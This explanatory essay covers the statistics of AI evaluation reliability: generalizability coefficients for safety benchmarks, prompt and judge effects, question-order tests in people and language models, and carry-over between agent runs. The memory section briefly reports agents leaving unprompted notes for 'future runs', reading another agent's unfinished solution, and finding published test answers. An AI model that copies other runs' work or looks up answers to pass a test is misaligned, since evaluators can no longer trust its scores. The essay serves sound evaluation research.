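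G excludes the effects that items, judges and prompts have on their own, because a hard item or a strict judge lowers every model's score equally and does not change the ranking. These effects matter if a model has to reach a fixed threshold, such as 95% safe answers. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* gives a second coefficient for that purpose, Φ, which also counts these effects as error and is therefore never higher than G.

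Adding items reduces only the terms that contain n_I. If a judge gives Model A higher scores for its style, it will probably do so on the thousandth item as well as the first. Suppose the variances are 4 for models, 36 for the interaction between model and item, 2 for model and judge, 1 for model and prompt, and 60 for the rest.

| Items | Judges | Prompts | Marks per model | Error variance | G |
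|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 3.96 | 0.50 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 1,200 | 3.08 | 0.56 |
| 400 | 3 | 1 | 1,200 | 1.81 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3 | 4 | 1,200 | 1.33 | 0.75 |

In the first row, the error variance is 36/100 + 2 + 1 + 60/100, or 3.96, and G is 4 / (4 + 3.96), or 0.50. Using twelve times as many items raises G only to 0.56, and even unlimited items could not raise it above 4 / (4 + 2 + 1), or 0.57. Spreading the same 1,200 marks over three judges and four prompts instead raises G to 0.75.

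Anand (2026) measured this limit in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, using 350,000 judgements of AI systems. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, G could not exceed 0.600 with a single judge, however many items were used. That limit was estimated from data on nine judges, including a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models as judges, the limit was 0.798, just below the usual standard of 0.8.

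Changing how the judge marks can help more than adding judges. In Anand's comparison on matched material, replacing a general marking guide with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers raised the limit from 0.623 to 0.798. In a smaller test, where the judge chose the better of two answers instead of marking each one, the limit was 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. That exceeds the median improvement of 7.0 points that Anand found in 53 published comparisons of this type, so evaluators who use this method need to show each pair in both orders.

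### What a coefficient of 0.251 means

Gringras applied generalizability theory to a composite safety score, the average over the four benchmarks and the four set-ups. Gemini lacked sycophancy results, so the calculation used five models. The estimated G was 0.251, which means about a quarter of the variance between the models' composite scores would carry over to other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same general kind.

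Gringras estimates the variance of the lasting differences at about 0.00069, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. A G of 0.251 then implies an error with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so a buyer could learn very little from a three-point lead on this composite.

The interval around the estimate runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the composite could be useless or very good. Gringras calculated this interval by resampling the five models with replacement 10,000 times, and five models are too few for a precise estimate. The estimate also depends on the analysis. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and a method that can include Gemini gives 0.37.

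Gringras's post about the earlier version of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported a G of 0.000 and suggested that it was mathematically necessary to report these benchmarks separately. The revised result supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody has yet established that this composite is reliable enough for decisions about release.

The interaction between model and benchmark was the largest source of variance in the calculation, at 58.8%, so scaffolds are not the main reason for the low estimate either. Resisting bias, resisting flattery and refusing the right requests may be different traits, in which case averaging them would give a low G even if every evaluator used the same protocol. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a single safety scale than for tying every result to its scaffold.

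Across all the answers, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But individual cases give the best evidence for treating a result as specific to its scaffold. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA, for example, differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst set-ups.

### Is the sensitivity shrinking?

Prompt wording may well matter less now than older studies suggest, and some of the largest effects may well have come from faulty scoring. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which accuracy varied by 76 points depending on formatting alone. In Messing's own test on MMLU, four prompt wordings produced scores between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompts accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the average score.

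A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the models wrote longer answers and many were cut off. Messing excluded this wording. Marking the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. The MMLU score of 21.10% described earlier came from a similar mismatch between prompt and scoring.

Two other cases fit this explanation. In late 2024, government institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model and got different results. According to Gringras's post, they traced this to how they extracted answers and how long they let the answers run. The second case is the format gap on BBQ, which was 16.2 points in the post and 4.8 in the revised study. The open-ended score was 99.2% both times, so the entire change came from the multiple-choice score, which rose from 83.0% to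 94.3%.

Small gaps near the top of the scale can still be important. Each BBQ percentage in the revised study comes from 600 answers. The multiple-choice version produced 34 unsafe answers and the open-ended version 5, a nearly sevenfold difference in failure rate. When models approach 100%, their scores have less room to vary, so a narrower spread in percentage points does not prove they have become more robust.

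An average score can also stay stable while results on individual questions change. For example, two models might each answer 97% of the questions correctly on a single try, but one always fails on the same questions, while the other has an independent 97% chance of success each time it tries any question.

The first model answers 97% of the questions correctly on all five tries, but the second does so for only about 86%, even though their single-try scores are the same.

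Gringras found that map-reduce lowered the average score on the questions about AI by only 0.8 points, but that 30.9% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A leaderboard would show only the change in the average, but the changes in individual answers would matter to anyone who needs a particular answer to be reliable.

For agents, the scaffold still matters when the leading models have similar scores. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs by 17 models under six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The published margins of error, which cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and scaffold, the margins overlapped for all 16 pairs.

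### Which effects average out

Repeated runs average out the randomness in a model's answers. Several wordings of a prompt average out the effect of phrasing, as long as they ask for the same thing. Messing requires them to share a task, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. Several judges average out their individual preferences. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score and the wording of the judge's prompt for less than 0.5%. An evaluator would therefore gain much more from adding a second judge than from adding a second wording of the judge's prompt.

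Averaging reduces error only if it covers the part of the protocol that causes the error. Messing used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, to simulate evaluations with one judge and one wording. With 2,000 matches, the 95% intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. Adding matches narrowed the intervals but left them centred on the result for that one judge and wording.

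Averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges share. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* shows this with simulated marks in which every AI judge favours longer texts. With four prompts and three judges, G was 0.93, and the marks agreed well with those of human raters. Only a direct check on text length revealed the bias, because a shared preference raises G just as a real difference between the texts would.

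Faulty scoring needs to be corrected, not averaged out. Averaging Chen's two success rates, 94.3% and 65.5%, gives 79.9%, which does not correspond to any actual success rate. The multiple-choice and open-ended scores are not interchangeable either, because the model can recognise an answer in one format but has to produce it in the other.

An average over scaffolds estimates how a model performs across scaffolds like those in the sample, but a company that has already chosen a scaffold needs the result for that one. For example, averaging Opus's sycophancy results for direct use and map-reduce gives 40.6%, which is not accurate for either set-up.

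## Do earlier questions change later answers?

Earlier questions in a session can change the answers to later ones. Pollsters have long known this about people. In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 people whether US president Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about his vice-president, Al Gore. Half heard the Clinton question first and half heard the Gore question first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, analysed the 447 people in the Clinton-first group and 432 in the Gore-first group who answered yes or no to both questions.

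| Order | Yes to both | Yes only to Clinton | Yes only to Gore | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton first | 0.4899 | 0.0447 | 0.1767 | 0.2886 |
| Gore first | 0.5625 | 0.0255 | 0.1991 | 0.2130 |

The first two columns add up to the share of people who trusted Clinton. That share was 0.535 when his question came first and 0.588 when it came second, an order effect of +0.053. Gore's share was 0.762 when his question came first and 0.667 when it came second, an order effect of −0.095. Gore's drop is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A single joint distribution that does not depend on question order cannot have both 0.762 and 0.667 as Gore's marginal.

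### The QQ equality

Although both ratings moved, the share of people who gave different answers to the two questions hardly changed. It was 0.0447 + 0.1767, or 0.221, with Clinton first and 0.0255 + 0.1991, or 0.225, with Gore first. Wang and Busemeyer proposed that this is a general rule, which they called the QQ (quantum question) equality. If M_AB is the probability that the answers disagree when question A comes first, and M_BA is the same probability when B comes first, then

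q = M_AB − M_BA = 0

In the poll, q was −0.003. Probability theory alone does not require a value so close to zero, because the two figures come from different groups of people who heard the questions in different orders.

One poll is weak evidence that q is exactly zero. The standard error of q here is about 0.028, so a true value of 0.05 would also fit the data. Wang, Busemeyer and two colleagues therefore collected 72 datasets in 2014. Costello and Watts reproduce the main results in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*. Sixty-six of the datasets were Pew Research Center surveys, including every available one from the previous decade that varied the order of two questions. Together, the Pew surveys showed clear order effects (p = 0.0004) but no significant departure from q = 0 (p = 0.46).

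Most of the 72 datasets are weak tests of the equality, because q has to be small when question order makes little difference, and only 17 had an order effect above 0.10. In those 17, q stayed small even when the order effect was large, which is good evidence for the equality.

The equality failed for a pair of questions about whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. Respondents answered the two questions differently 34% of the time in one order and 19% in the other, so q was 0.15. The interviewers had given background on each player just before asking about him. Wang and Busemeyer had expected the failure because their derivation assumes that only the previous answer changes the conditions for the next question. Costello and Watts add that the equality does not seem to hold when the questions are not consecutive. Many AI evaluations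 supply new material with each question, so there is little reason to expect the equality to hold for them.

### Why a quantum model predicts the equality

Wang and Busemeyer's model uses the mathematics of quantum theory to describe judgements, without requiring anything quantum to happen in the brain. In the simplest version, a person's belief is an arrow of length 1 on a flat sheet. Each question has two axes at right angles, one for yes and one for no, and the probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis. Answering moves the arrow onto the axis of the chosen answer, so the probabilities for the next question depend on this new position.

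Let φ be the angle between the yes axes of A and B. After either answer to A, the chance of the opposite answer to B is sin²φ. The two answers therefore disagree with probability sin²φ whatever the person believed at the start, and this probability is the same in either order because reversing the questions does not change φ. In one of Wang and Busemeyer's illustrations, the axes are 45° apart, and the chance of a yes is 0.70 for Clinton and 0.96 for Gore when each is asked about first. The chance is 0.50 for each when asked about second, and the answers disagree half the time in both orders.

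The flat version does not fit the real poll. It predicts that people switch answers equally often after a yes and after a no, but 8% of those who said yes to Clinton then said no to Gore, while 38% of those who said no to Clinton then said yes to Gore. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, derived a full set of such predictions and found that most existing datasets violate them.

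A model with more dimensions can represent an answer by a plane or a larger space instead of a single axis. It no longer has to make those extra predictions, but the QQ equality still follows. Let P and Q be the projections for a yes to A and a yes to B. If A comes first, the probability that the answers agree is the expected value, for the person's initial belief, of

PQP + (1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P) = 1 − P − Q + PQ + QP

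Swapping P and Q leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the answers agree equally often in both orders. Supporters of the model give this prediction so much weight because it has no adjustable parameters.

The model also predicts that answering B can change a person's answer when A is asked again. In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, Busemeyer and Wang (2017) asked 325 people one question, then a second, then the first again, and reported support for this prediction. However, in *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements*, Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2015) point out that the standard quantum model cannot describe people who show order effects but still give the same answer when a question is repeated.

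### A classical habit that also satisfies the equality

The QQ equality does not need a quantum model. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that a simple habit produces it too. Suppose a person repeats the first answer with probability r, whatever the second question is, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. Let u and v be the probabilities of a yes to A and to B when each comes first. The answers can disagree only when the person does not repeat, so

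M_AB = (1 − r) [u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v]

Reversing the order swaps u and v, which leaves the expression unchanged, so q is always 0. The habit still causes order effects. With r = 0.3, u = 0.5 and v = 0.8, the rate of yes to A rises from 0.50 to 0.59 when A comes second, and the rate of yes to B falls from 0.80 to 0.71 when B comes second. The two answers disagree 35% of the time in either order.

When people repeat their earlier answer, the two ratings move closer together, as happened with Clinton and Gore. The ratings always move by equal amounts in opposite directions, even when people hold different opinions and repeat themselves at different rates. The poll's shifts of +0.053 and −0.095 are compatible with this because the difference in their sizes is within sampling error.

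Another Gallup poll is incompatible with the repetition explanation. In 1996, Gallup asked how many white people dislike black people and how many black people dislike white people. The share answering "many" or "almost all" was higher for each question when it came second, by 12.3 and 9.9 percentage points, and repetition cannot raise both shares. Kang also notes that repetition should produce larger shifts when the two ratings start further apart, but that the 2014 study found almost no such relationship (a correlation of 0.04).

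Repetition therefore does not fully explain how people answer polls, but it does show that we cannot infer the process behind the answers from the equality. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* treats order effects and the equality as evidence that judgements do not commute, meaning that their order affects the result. Costello and Watts explain the same equality with a classical model in which people make noisy estimates and each question primes the next. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi obtain it from models more general than quantum theory.

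### The contextuality criterion for two questions

When two questions, A and B, are asked in both orders, Contextuality-by-Default treats each question as having a first-place version and a second-place version. Let OE_A and OE_B be the order effects on A and B. Under a coupling that makes the two versions of A match as often as possible, they differ with probability |OE_A|, and the two versions of B differ with probability at least |OE_B|.

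Whenever A and B disagree in one order but agree in the other, at least one of the two answers must have changed. If a single coupling reaches the minimum for both questions, it follows that

|q| ≤ |OE_A| + |OE_B|

Kang calls the right-hand side the order-sensitivity score, or OSS. Results with |q| above OSS are contextual, and the cyclic criterion given earlier implies that all others are noncontextual. For a loop of two, s_odd is 2|q| and Δ is 2 × OSS, so the criterion reduces to |q| ≤ OSS.

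In the Clinton–Gore poll, |q| is 0.003 and OSS is 0.148 (0.053 + 0.095), so the results are noncontextual by a wide margin. The baseball results violate the QQ equality but are also noncontextual, with |q| at 0.151 and OSS at 0.250. The projective quantum model predicts that q is 0, which always meets the criterion for noncontextuality, so the model never produces contextual results for two questions asked in two orders. The polls that best support the model show no contextuality of this kind.

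### An audit of Qwen3-4B

Kang applied both tests to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model. Instead of sampling many answers, Kang read the probabilities that the model assigned to the two permitted answers and built the full table for each order as follows:

1. Ask the first question and record the probability of each answer.
2. Make two copies of the conversation and write one of the answers into each, as the model's own reply.
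3. Ask the second question in both copies and record the probabilities again.
4. Repeat the procedure with the questions in reverse order.

If the model says yes to A with probability 0.6, and after that yes says no to B with probability 0.2, the sequence yes–no has probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The branching measures how the model answers the second question after each possible first answer, including first answers it would almost never give.

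Kang used 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from older surveys, three repeated survey questions with different names (Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, for example), and five were new, such as whether to interview each of two job candidates. For the 13 survey-style pairs, the model replied with the letter A or B. Kang ran these pairs twice, swapping the meanings of the letters the second time, and averaged the results.

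Five pairs satisfied the QQ equality to within 0.02 and 13 violated it. By the contextuality criterion, 16 pairs were noncontextual, none were certified as contextual, and two were too close to the boundary to classify.

These verdicts mean little, because the model was nearly certain of its answers in 17 of the 18 pairs. Kang counts a pair as near-certain if one answer had a probability above 0.99 in more than half of the measurements. The assignment of letters to answers also strongly affected the results. For Clinton and Gore, q was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, so the average of 0.18 is far from both. Swapping the letters changed the QQ verdict for four of the 13 pairs.

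Kang then told the model to answer as an average adult American survey respondent would have in the year of the original survey. The model's answers were still near-certain for seven of the eight pairs tested this way, and again no pair was certified as contextual. But q for one pair from 1979 went from −0.01 to −1.00, so the instruction changed which answers the model was certain of.

### Why near-certain answers make the test uninformative

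Suppose a model is asked two questions in each order and gives every answer with probability 1. Within each order, the two answers then either always agree or always disagree. Reversing the order may change one answer, both or neither.

| Answers that change with the order | Size of q | OSS | QQ equality | Contextual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Holds | No |
| One | 1 | 1 | Fails | No |
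| Both | 0 | 2 | Holds | No |

The contextuality criterion cannot fail in any of these cases. The QQ equality shows only whether exactly one answer changed, which many different processes could cause. For one of Kang's question pairs, the averaged results in one order were yes to both questions 39% of the time and no to both 61% of the time. In the other order, they were always no to both. The two answers never disagreed, so q was 0, even though each question had an order effect of 0.39. A model that always copies its first answer would produce these results, but so would a model that works out each answer separately and gets the same one both times.

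Averaging over the letters can also create contextuality. Suppose that, with either assignment of letters, the answers disagree when A comes first and agree when B comes first, while the answer to B stays the same in both orders. Then q is 1. The answer to A changes from no to yes with one assignment and from yes to no with the other, so each set of results has an OSS of 1 and is noncontextual. Averaging cancels the two shifts in A, which reduces OSS to 0 but leaves q at 1, so the pooled results are contextual. An evaluator should therefore apply the criterion to each version of the protocol before averaging.

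Polls of people avoid near-certainty because they combine many respondents with different opinions. A model under a single prompt is more like one respondent. Kang suggests using a range of personas or models to add variety, and points out that sampling the same model repeatedly would not add it. The evaluator would still have to report the results separately, because positive and negative values of q can cancel in the total.

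### Order effects in other models

Near-certain answers are also common in other models. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, including the one Kang used. When the 19 models trained to follow instructions were asked only the second question in each test pair, they answered with at least 99% certainty in about 67% of pairs.

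Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" into the conversation as the model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured the effect on its answer to another, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The test used 3,600 ordered pairs of questions about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. Switching the first answer changed the probability of a yes to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the other, which has only 0.6 billion parameters. The effect persisted in the two largest models, at 12 and 6 points.

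In 15 of the 19 instruction-trained models, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for fewer than half of the question pairs, so the models were not simply repeating themselves. Some of the shifts toward "No" make sense, because calling chess a sport is a reason not to call it mainly a hobby. But the direction of the shift also depended on the system prompt. In Kang's model, a first "Yes" made a second more likely in 12% of pairs when the model acted as a survey respondent, and in 81% when it acted as a helpful assistant. A correction for question order estimated under one prompt could therefore make the results worse under another.

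Armstrong's experiment shows that an earlier answer affects a later one, but it does not provide values of q or OSS, because Armstrong fixed the first answers instead of recording how often the models would give them. Both Armstrong and Kang switched off extended reasoning and tested models released in 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effects may differ in current models that reason at length before answering.

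*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) reports that order also mattered when Google's Gemini filled in a whole questionnaire in one call. The study compared the answers of simulated Korean respondents with a real survey of media use. Putting the questions in random order reduced the average error from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points and did not reverse any of the biases. But for some questions, changing the order moved the result by about as much as the average error. An evaluator could draw the same broad conclusions from either order but could not rely on the figure for a single question.

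People do not always show order effects where models do. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) used questions about affordable housing nearby and farther away, in random order. The order changed the estimated effect of distance in all four models tested, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, but the study detected no change in people. It did not directly test whether the models were more sensitive to order than people, so order may still have a smaller effect on people.

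### Definite values and non-invasive evaluation

Answers given in different orders fit one joint distribution if two assumptions hold. Torres Alegre and Mora Jiménez (2026) state these assumptions in *Operational Noncommutativity in Sequential Metacognitive Judgments* for people who judge their own thinking, for example by rating their confidence and then the chance that they made an error. The same reasoning applies to any set of questions.

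- Definite values: in each session, every question has a fixed answer that the respondent would give if asked, whether or not anyone asks it.
- Non-invasive evaluation: asking one question does not change the answer that any other question would get.

With three yes/no questions, the first assumption gives every session one of eight lists of answers, such as "yes, no, yes". The shares of sessions with each list form a joint distribution for all three questions. Under the second assumption, an evaluator who asks A and then B gets the answers that were already on the list. If the evaluator also chooses the questions independently of the lists, for example at random, the results for every pair, in either order, are marginals of the same joint distribution.

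Two testable consequences follow. The average answer to a question cannot depend on which question came before it, and the disagreement rates for three questions must satisfy the inequality used to rule out a joint distribution in the earlier three-question example.

Some arguments that classical probability cannot explain order effects implicitly rely on these assumptions. *Open Systems, Quantum Probability, and Logic for Quantum-like Modeling* argues that "A is yes and B is yes" is the same event as "B is yes and A is yes", so its probability cannot depend on the order. This is correct only if A and B stand for the same quantities in both orders, which they don't if answering one question changes the answer to the other.

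Wang and Busemeyer object that a classical model with a different joint distribution for each question order merely redescribes the data. Their objection is fair if the two distributions are unconstrained. It does not apply to the repetition habit, which links the two orders through a single number, r, and makes predictions that can be wrong, as they were for the 1996 poll.

### Whether "genuine non-commutativity" means more than a change of state

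Torres Alegre and Mora Jiménez describe order dependence as genuine non-commutativity when no model satisfying both assumptions can reproduce the results. They write that their criterion separates classical explanations, in which an evaluation disturbs the respondent's state, from irreducibly non-commutative dynamics.

The criterion cannot make that distinction, because an ordinary change of state violates the assumption that evaluation is non-invasive. The person who repeats their first answer 30% of the time says yes to B 80% of the time when it comes first and 71% of the time when it comes second. No model with definite values and non-invasive evaluation can produce both rates, so the criterion would classify the habit as genuinely non-commutative, although it is entirely classical.

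Their worked example has the same problem. The respondent's state is a point on a sphere, and there are three evaluations, one for each axis. Each evaluation measures the point's position along its axis, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then rotates the point by 60° about that axis. From the same starting point, the second evaluation gives 0.39 if it follows the first and 0.89 if it follows the third. The point has an exact position throughout, nothing is random, and an ordinary program could carry out the rotations.

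Torres Alegre and Mora Jiménez accept part of this reply. They say rejecting their classical model may only mean that one evaluation changed the classical state in a way that affected the next. They leave open whether anyone can derive useful limits on classical models that drop the second assumption. Without further restrictions, such models can fit any results, including contextual ones, as the short program described earlier did.

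If the questions come in random order, fixed differences between respondents or sessions cannot cause an order effect, however many latent traits the analyst adds, so an order effect means that something changed during the session. "Invasive evaluation" would be a more accurate name for what the test detects, because it leaves open whether the process is classical.

The earlier part of a conversation can change a language model's later answers. Armstrong found that each first answer shifted the model's internal activity along a particular direction. Removing that direction eliminated at least 83% of the effect on later answers in every model tested. In the instruction-trained models, removing a random direction instead left most of the effect in place.

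Asking each question in a separate call prevents earlier questions from influencing later answers, as long as nothing carries over between calls, but the results then describe only how the model answers isolated questions. If people will use the model in long conversations, the evaluator needs to randomize the question order and report separate results for each question when it came first and when it came later.

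## Does memory carry effects from one test to the next?

Effects can carry over between tests run as separate calls, because many agents now keep notes between sessions and work on files, databases and websites that outlast a run. An evaluator who counts ten runs as ten trials assumes that every run starts from the same conditions and tests the same system. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a theory of what evaluations can establish, makes this assumption an explicit axiom. It requires that the same input always get the same reply, so no state may pass from one test to the next. The axiom allows randomness, because Mahran counts the random seed as part of the input, but it rules out even a cache that the system writes between two tests.

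### Four places where a trace can persist

The first question in a conversation can affect the answer to the second, so both are parts of one trial. Starting a new conversation removes this effect.

An agent's stored memory persists across conversations, so a second run tests the model together with whatever the first run stored. The two runs therefore test different configurations under the same name. Agents may also store things without being asked. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents twice wrote unprompted memory notes addressed to "future runs".

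The environment includes files, databases, accounts and websites. If an evaluator wipes the agent's memory but not the environment, the agent is the same but the task may have changed. In the same study of coding agents, one run read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) examines how agents can also find published test answers with their search tools. Carry-over has happened in real tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how it happened through material that one agent left online for others. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* quotes Anthropic's observation that it happened through search queries that websites turned into lasting pages.

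Training on test material changes the model's weights, and starting a new conversation, clearing the memory or resetting the environment does not undo that change. Runs of the trained model can still be independent of one another, so a check for links between runs would not detect the training. But the trained model is a different system from the one that existed before, and its score may measure recall of the test material.

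### When is a run over?

An evaluator usually scores an agent's work when the agent stops. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, argue that this score counts as the final result of a separate trial only under two conditions:

- Outcome finality: later events cannot change the result that the evaluator reports.
- Cross-unit separation: one run cannot change the relevant conditions or the outcome of another.

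A run's result can be settled without the next run being separate from it, and vice versa. Suppose an agent asks a service to change a record and stops before the service has done so. If the evaluator waits for the change, the first result is settled, but the next run starts with the altered record. If the evaluator instead gives the next run its own copy of the service, that run is protected, but the first result remains unsettled. Separate runs can still have correlated results. For example, both may fail because the task is hard, without either affecting the other.

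Casheekar and Tangirala demonstrated both problems by replaying fixed tool calls without a language model. A local service carried out each requested change after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds, with 50 trials for each delay. The actions were identical under both scoring methods, but 50 of the 200 trials counted as successes when scored at the moment the agent stopped, and all 200 did when scored after the service had finished.

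In the separation test, run A requested a change, and run B then started by setting its own value in the service. B succeeded if that value was still there at scoring.

| Set-up | Pairs in which A changed B's result |
|---|---|
| Shared service | 150 of 200 |
| Separate storage for each run | 0 of 200 |
| Verified reset before B starts | 0 of 200 |
| Shared service, but A requests no change | 0 of 200 |
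| Shared service, but B runs before A | 0 of 200 |

The verified reset waited for A's change to finish, then restored the starting value and checked it. Resetting sooner could have failed, because the delayed change might have arrived after the reset.

The design fixed these rates in advance. With no delay, B's starting value overwrote A's finished change, but with any delay, A's change arrived later and overwrote B's value. Three of the four delays were above zero, so the rate was 75%, and a different choice of delays would have produced a different rate. The replay shows how carry-over can happen and that isolation or a proper reset stops it in this system. It does not estimate how often carry-over affects real benchmarks.

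To see whether readers could judge this for real benchmarks, Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documents of ten agent protocols, including SWE-bench, WebArena and τ-bench.

| Topic in the public documents | Explicit | Partial | Not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset or deliberate retention of state | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment of unfinished operations | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
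| Evidence that runs are separate | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the protocols therefore describe a reset, but few document everything it covers or how to check that it worked. One reviewer did all the coding, and Casheekar and Tangirala chose the ten protocols deliberately, so the counts apply only to those ten. Even a well-documented reset does not guarantee correct scores. τ-bench is one of the three protocols with explicit evidence of separation because it rebuilds its database between runs, but the scoring error in Chen's study of that benchmark arose within single sessions, where such a rebuild does not help.

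### What success in every run means

Evaluators often want to know whether an agent succeeds every time. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the probability that k independent and identically distributed trials of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate for a task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 0.54. The formula treats every pair alike, which makes sense only if the runs are interchangeable.

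Suppose an agent solves a task half the time from a fresh start and stores the solution whenever it succeeds. It then finds the solution in every later run and succeeds again. Its success rates for the first three runs are 50%, 75% and 87.5%. The chance that all three succeed is 50%, because success in the first run guarantees the rest. With three fresh starts, it would be 12.5%. Casheekar and Tangirala note more generally that the formula still gives a number for linked runs, but that number no longer estimates the chance that k independent trials all succeed.

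The average is also misleading, and adding runs moves it further from the agent's 50% success rate from a fresh start. It is 71% over three runs and 88% over eight.

Runs can also be linked by a condition that they share, such as the same cached data, without any run changing the next. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves a limit for this case. Let p(h) be the success rate under a hidden condition h, and let the runs be independent once h is fixed. Then

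P(all k succeed) = E[p(h)^k] ≥ (E[p(h)])^k

where E is the average over the hidden conditions. If p(h) is 0.9 for half of the batches and 0.5 for the other half, the average success rate is 0.7. Three runs in the same batch all succeed with probability 0.43, compared with 0.34 for independent runs. At least one of the three succeeds with probability 0.94 instead of 0.97.

The paper suggests using the gap between the two sides of the inequality to check for hidden links between runs. A large positive gap is a reason to investigate, but a small one does not prove that the runs are independent. Some links can make the gap negative, which a shared hidden condition cannot do. For example, if two runs compete for the last ticket on a flight, exactly one succeeds, so the average success rate is 0.5 and the chance that both succeed is zero, below the 0.25 expected for independent runs.

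An evaluator also has to distinguish carry-over from ordinary variation. Wiedmann and colleagues found that repeated runs of one configuration vary widely, so a difference between one first run and one second run is weak evidence that memory had any effect. The evaluator needs many pairs of runs, including some with the memory cleared between the two runs.

### The order in which an agent stores its memories

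Two agents that have been through the same events may remember different things. Memory software has limited room, so it drops or summarizes some records, and which ones can depend on the order in which they arrive. *RoutePrism* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by building an agent's memory twice from the same records, once in their listed order and once in reverse, without changing their text or dates.

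The main test used 63 questions about 29 simulated users, each with four to seven records. Two memory programs each received a user's records in two different orders. One program grouped records with similar wording and kept only the last to arrive in each group. The other kept the three latest arrivals. The overlap between the memories from the two orders (the records in both as a share of the records in either) averaged only 0.057 for the grouping program and 0.166 for the other. With both programs, answers differed between the two orders far more often than between repeated calls with the same memory.

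This effect showed up in average accuracy for only one of the programs. Reversing the order raised accuracy by 44 percentage points with the grouping program, because useful records tended to come early in the lists and the program favoured late ones. With the program that kept the latest three, accuracy rose by only 3 points (interval −18 to +24). Many of its answers changed, but gains on some questions offset losses on others.

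Xu and colleagues then examined cases where changing the order had removed a record that directly supported the correct answer. They either put the record back or inserted one of equal length that did not support the answer.

| Memory program | Record present | Record absent | Record restored | Other record inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping | 87.5% | 21.0% | 88.1% | 28.0% |
| Latest three | 94.0% | 26.9% | 91.7% | 16.7% |

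The missing record therefore explains the lost accuracy in these cases. The team selected them because a useful record had gone missing, so they are not typical. Restoring the record also produced large gains for three other proprietary models, but for the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, the gain with the grouping program was 21 points and the interval included zero.

On 470 questions with much longer histories, the effect was the opposite. With a program that kept the latest eight sessions, 20.6% of answers were correct in the original order and 8.1% in reverse, partly because questions about updated facts depend on recent sessions. No single correction for storage order could fit both sets of questions.

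Other memory programs were less sensitive to order. One kept every record, and reversing the order changed nothing that the model saw. Another, A-MEM, changed its internal labels but not the text it passed to the model. The grouping program is a simple design made for studying this failure, so its results don't estimate how commercial assistants would behave. Still, if an agent with limited memory takes the same tests in a different order, it may start the next test with different information.

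### Moved records and wrong records

In a second study, *REPLAYLENS*, the same team (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of the records' order and content separately. They let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read a whole log of 24 past choices and their scores, then asked it to choose among the same four options again. Swapping scores between options changed 81% of its decisions, after a correction for random variation. Moving each option together with its score to another place in the log changed none.

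Order mattered again when the log had to pass through a memory with room for 16 records. A program that discarded the oldest arrivals kept different records when the order changed, and 57% of the model's decisions were different. The average quality of those decisions barely changed, from 0.673 to 0.668. Three other programs with the same capacity kept the same information in either order.

The team also trained two simple memory programs to make the same choices. Their decisions matched when they had the original histories and when they had no history. After the team moved intact records around, one program's decisions stayed the same while the other's changed in 54% to 80% of cases, depending on the training run. This is another case of equifinality, because the programs made the same choices but used memory differently. Two agents with equal scores may therefore respond differently to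 the same earlier tests.
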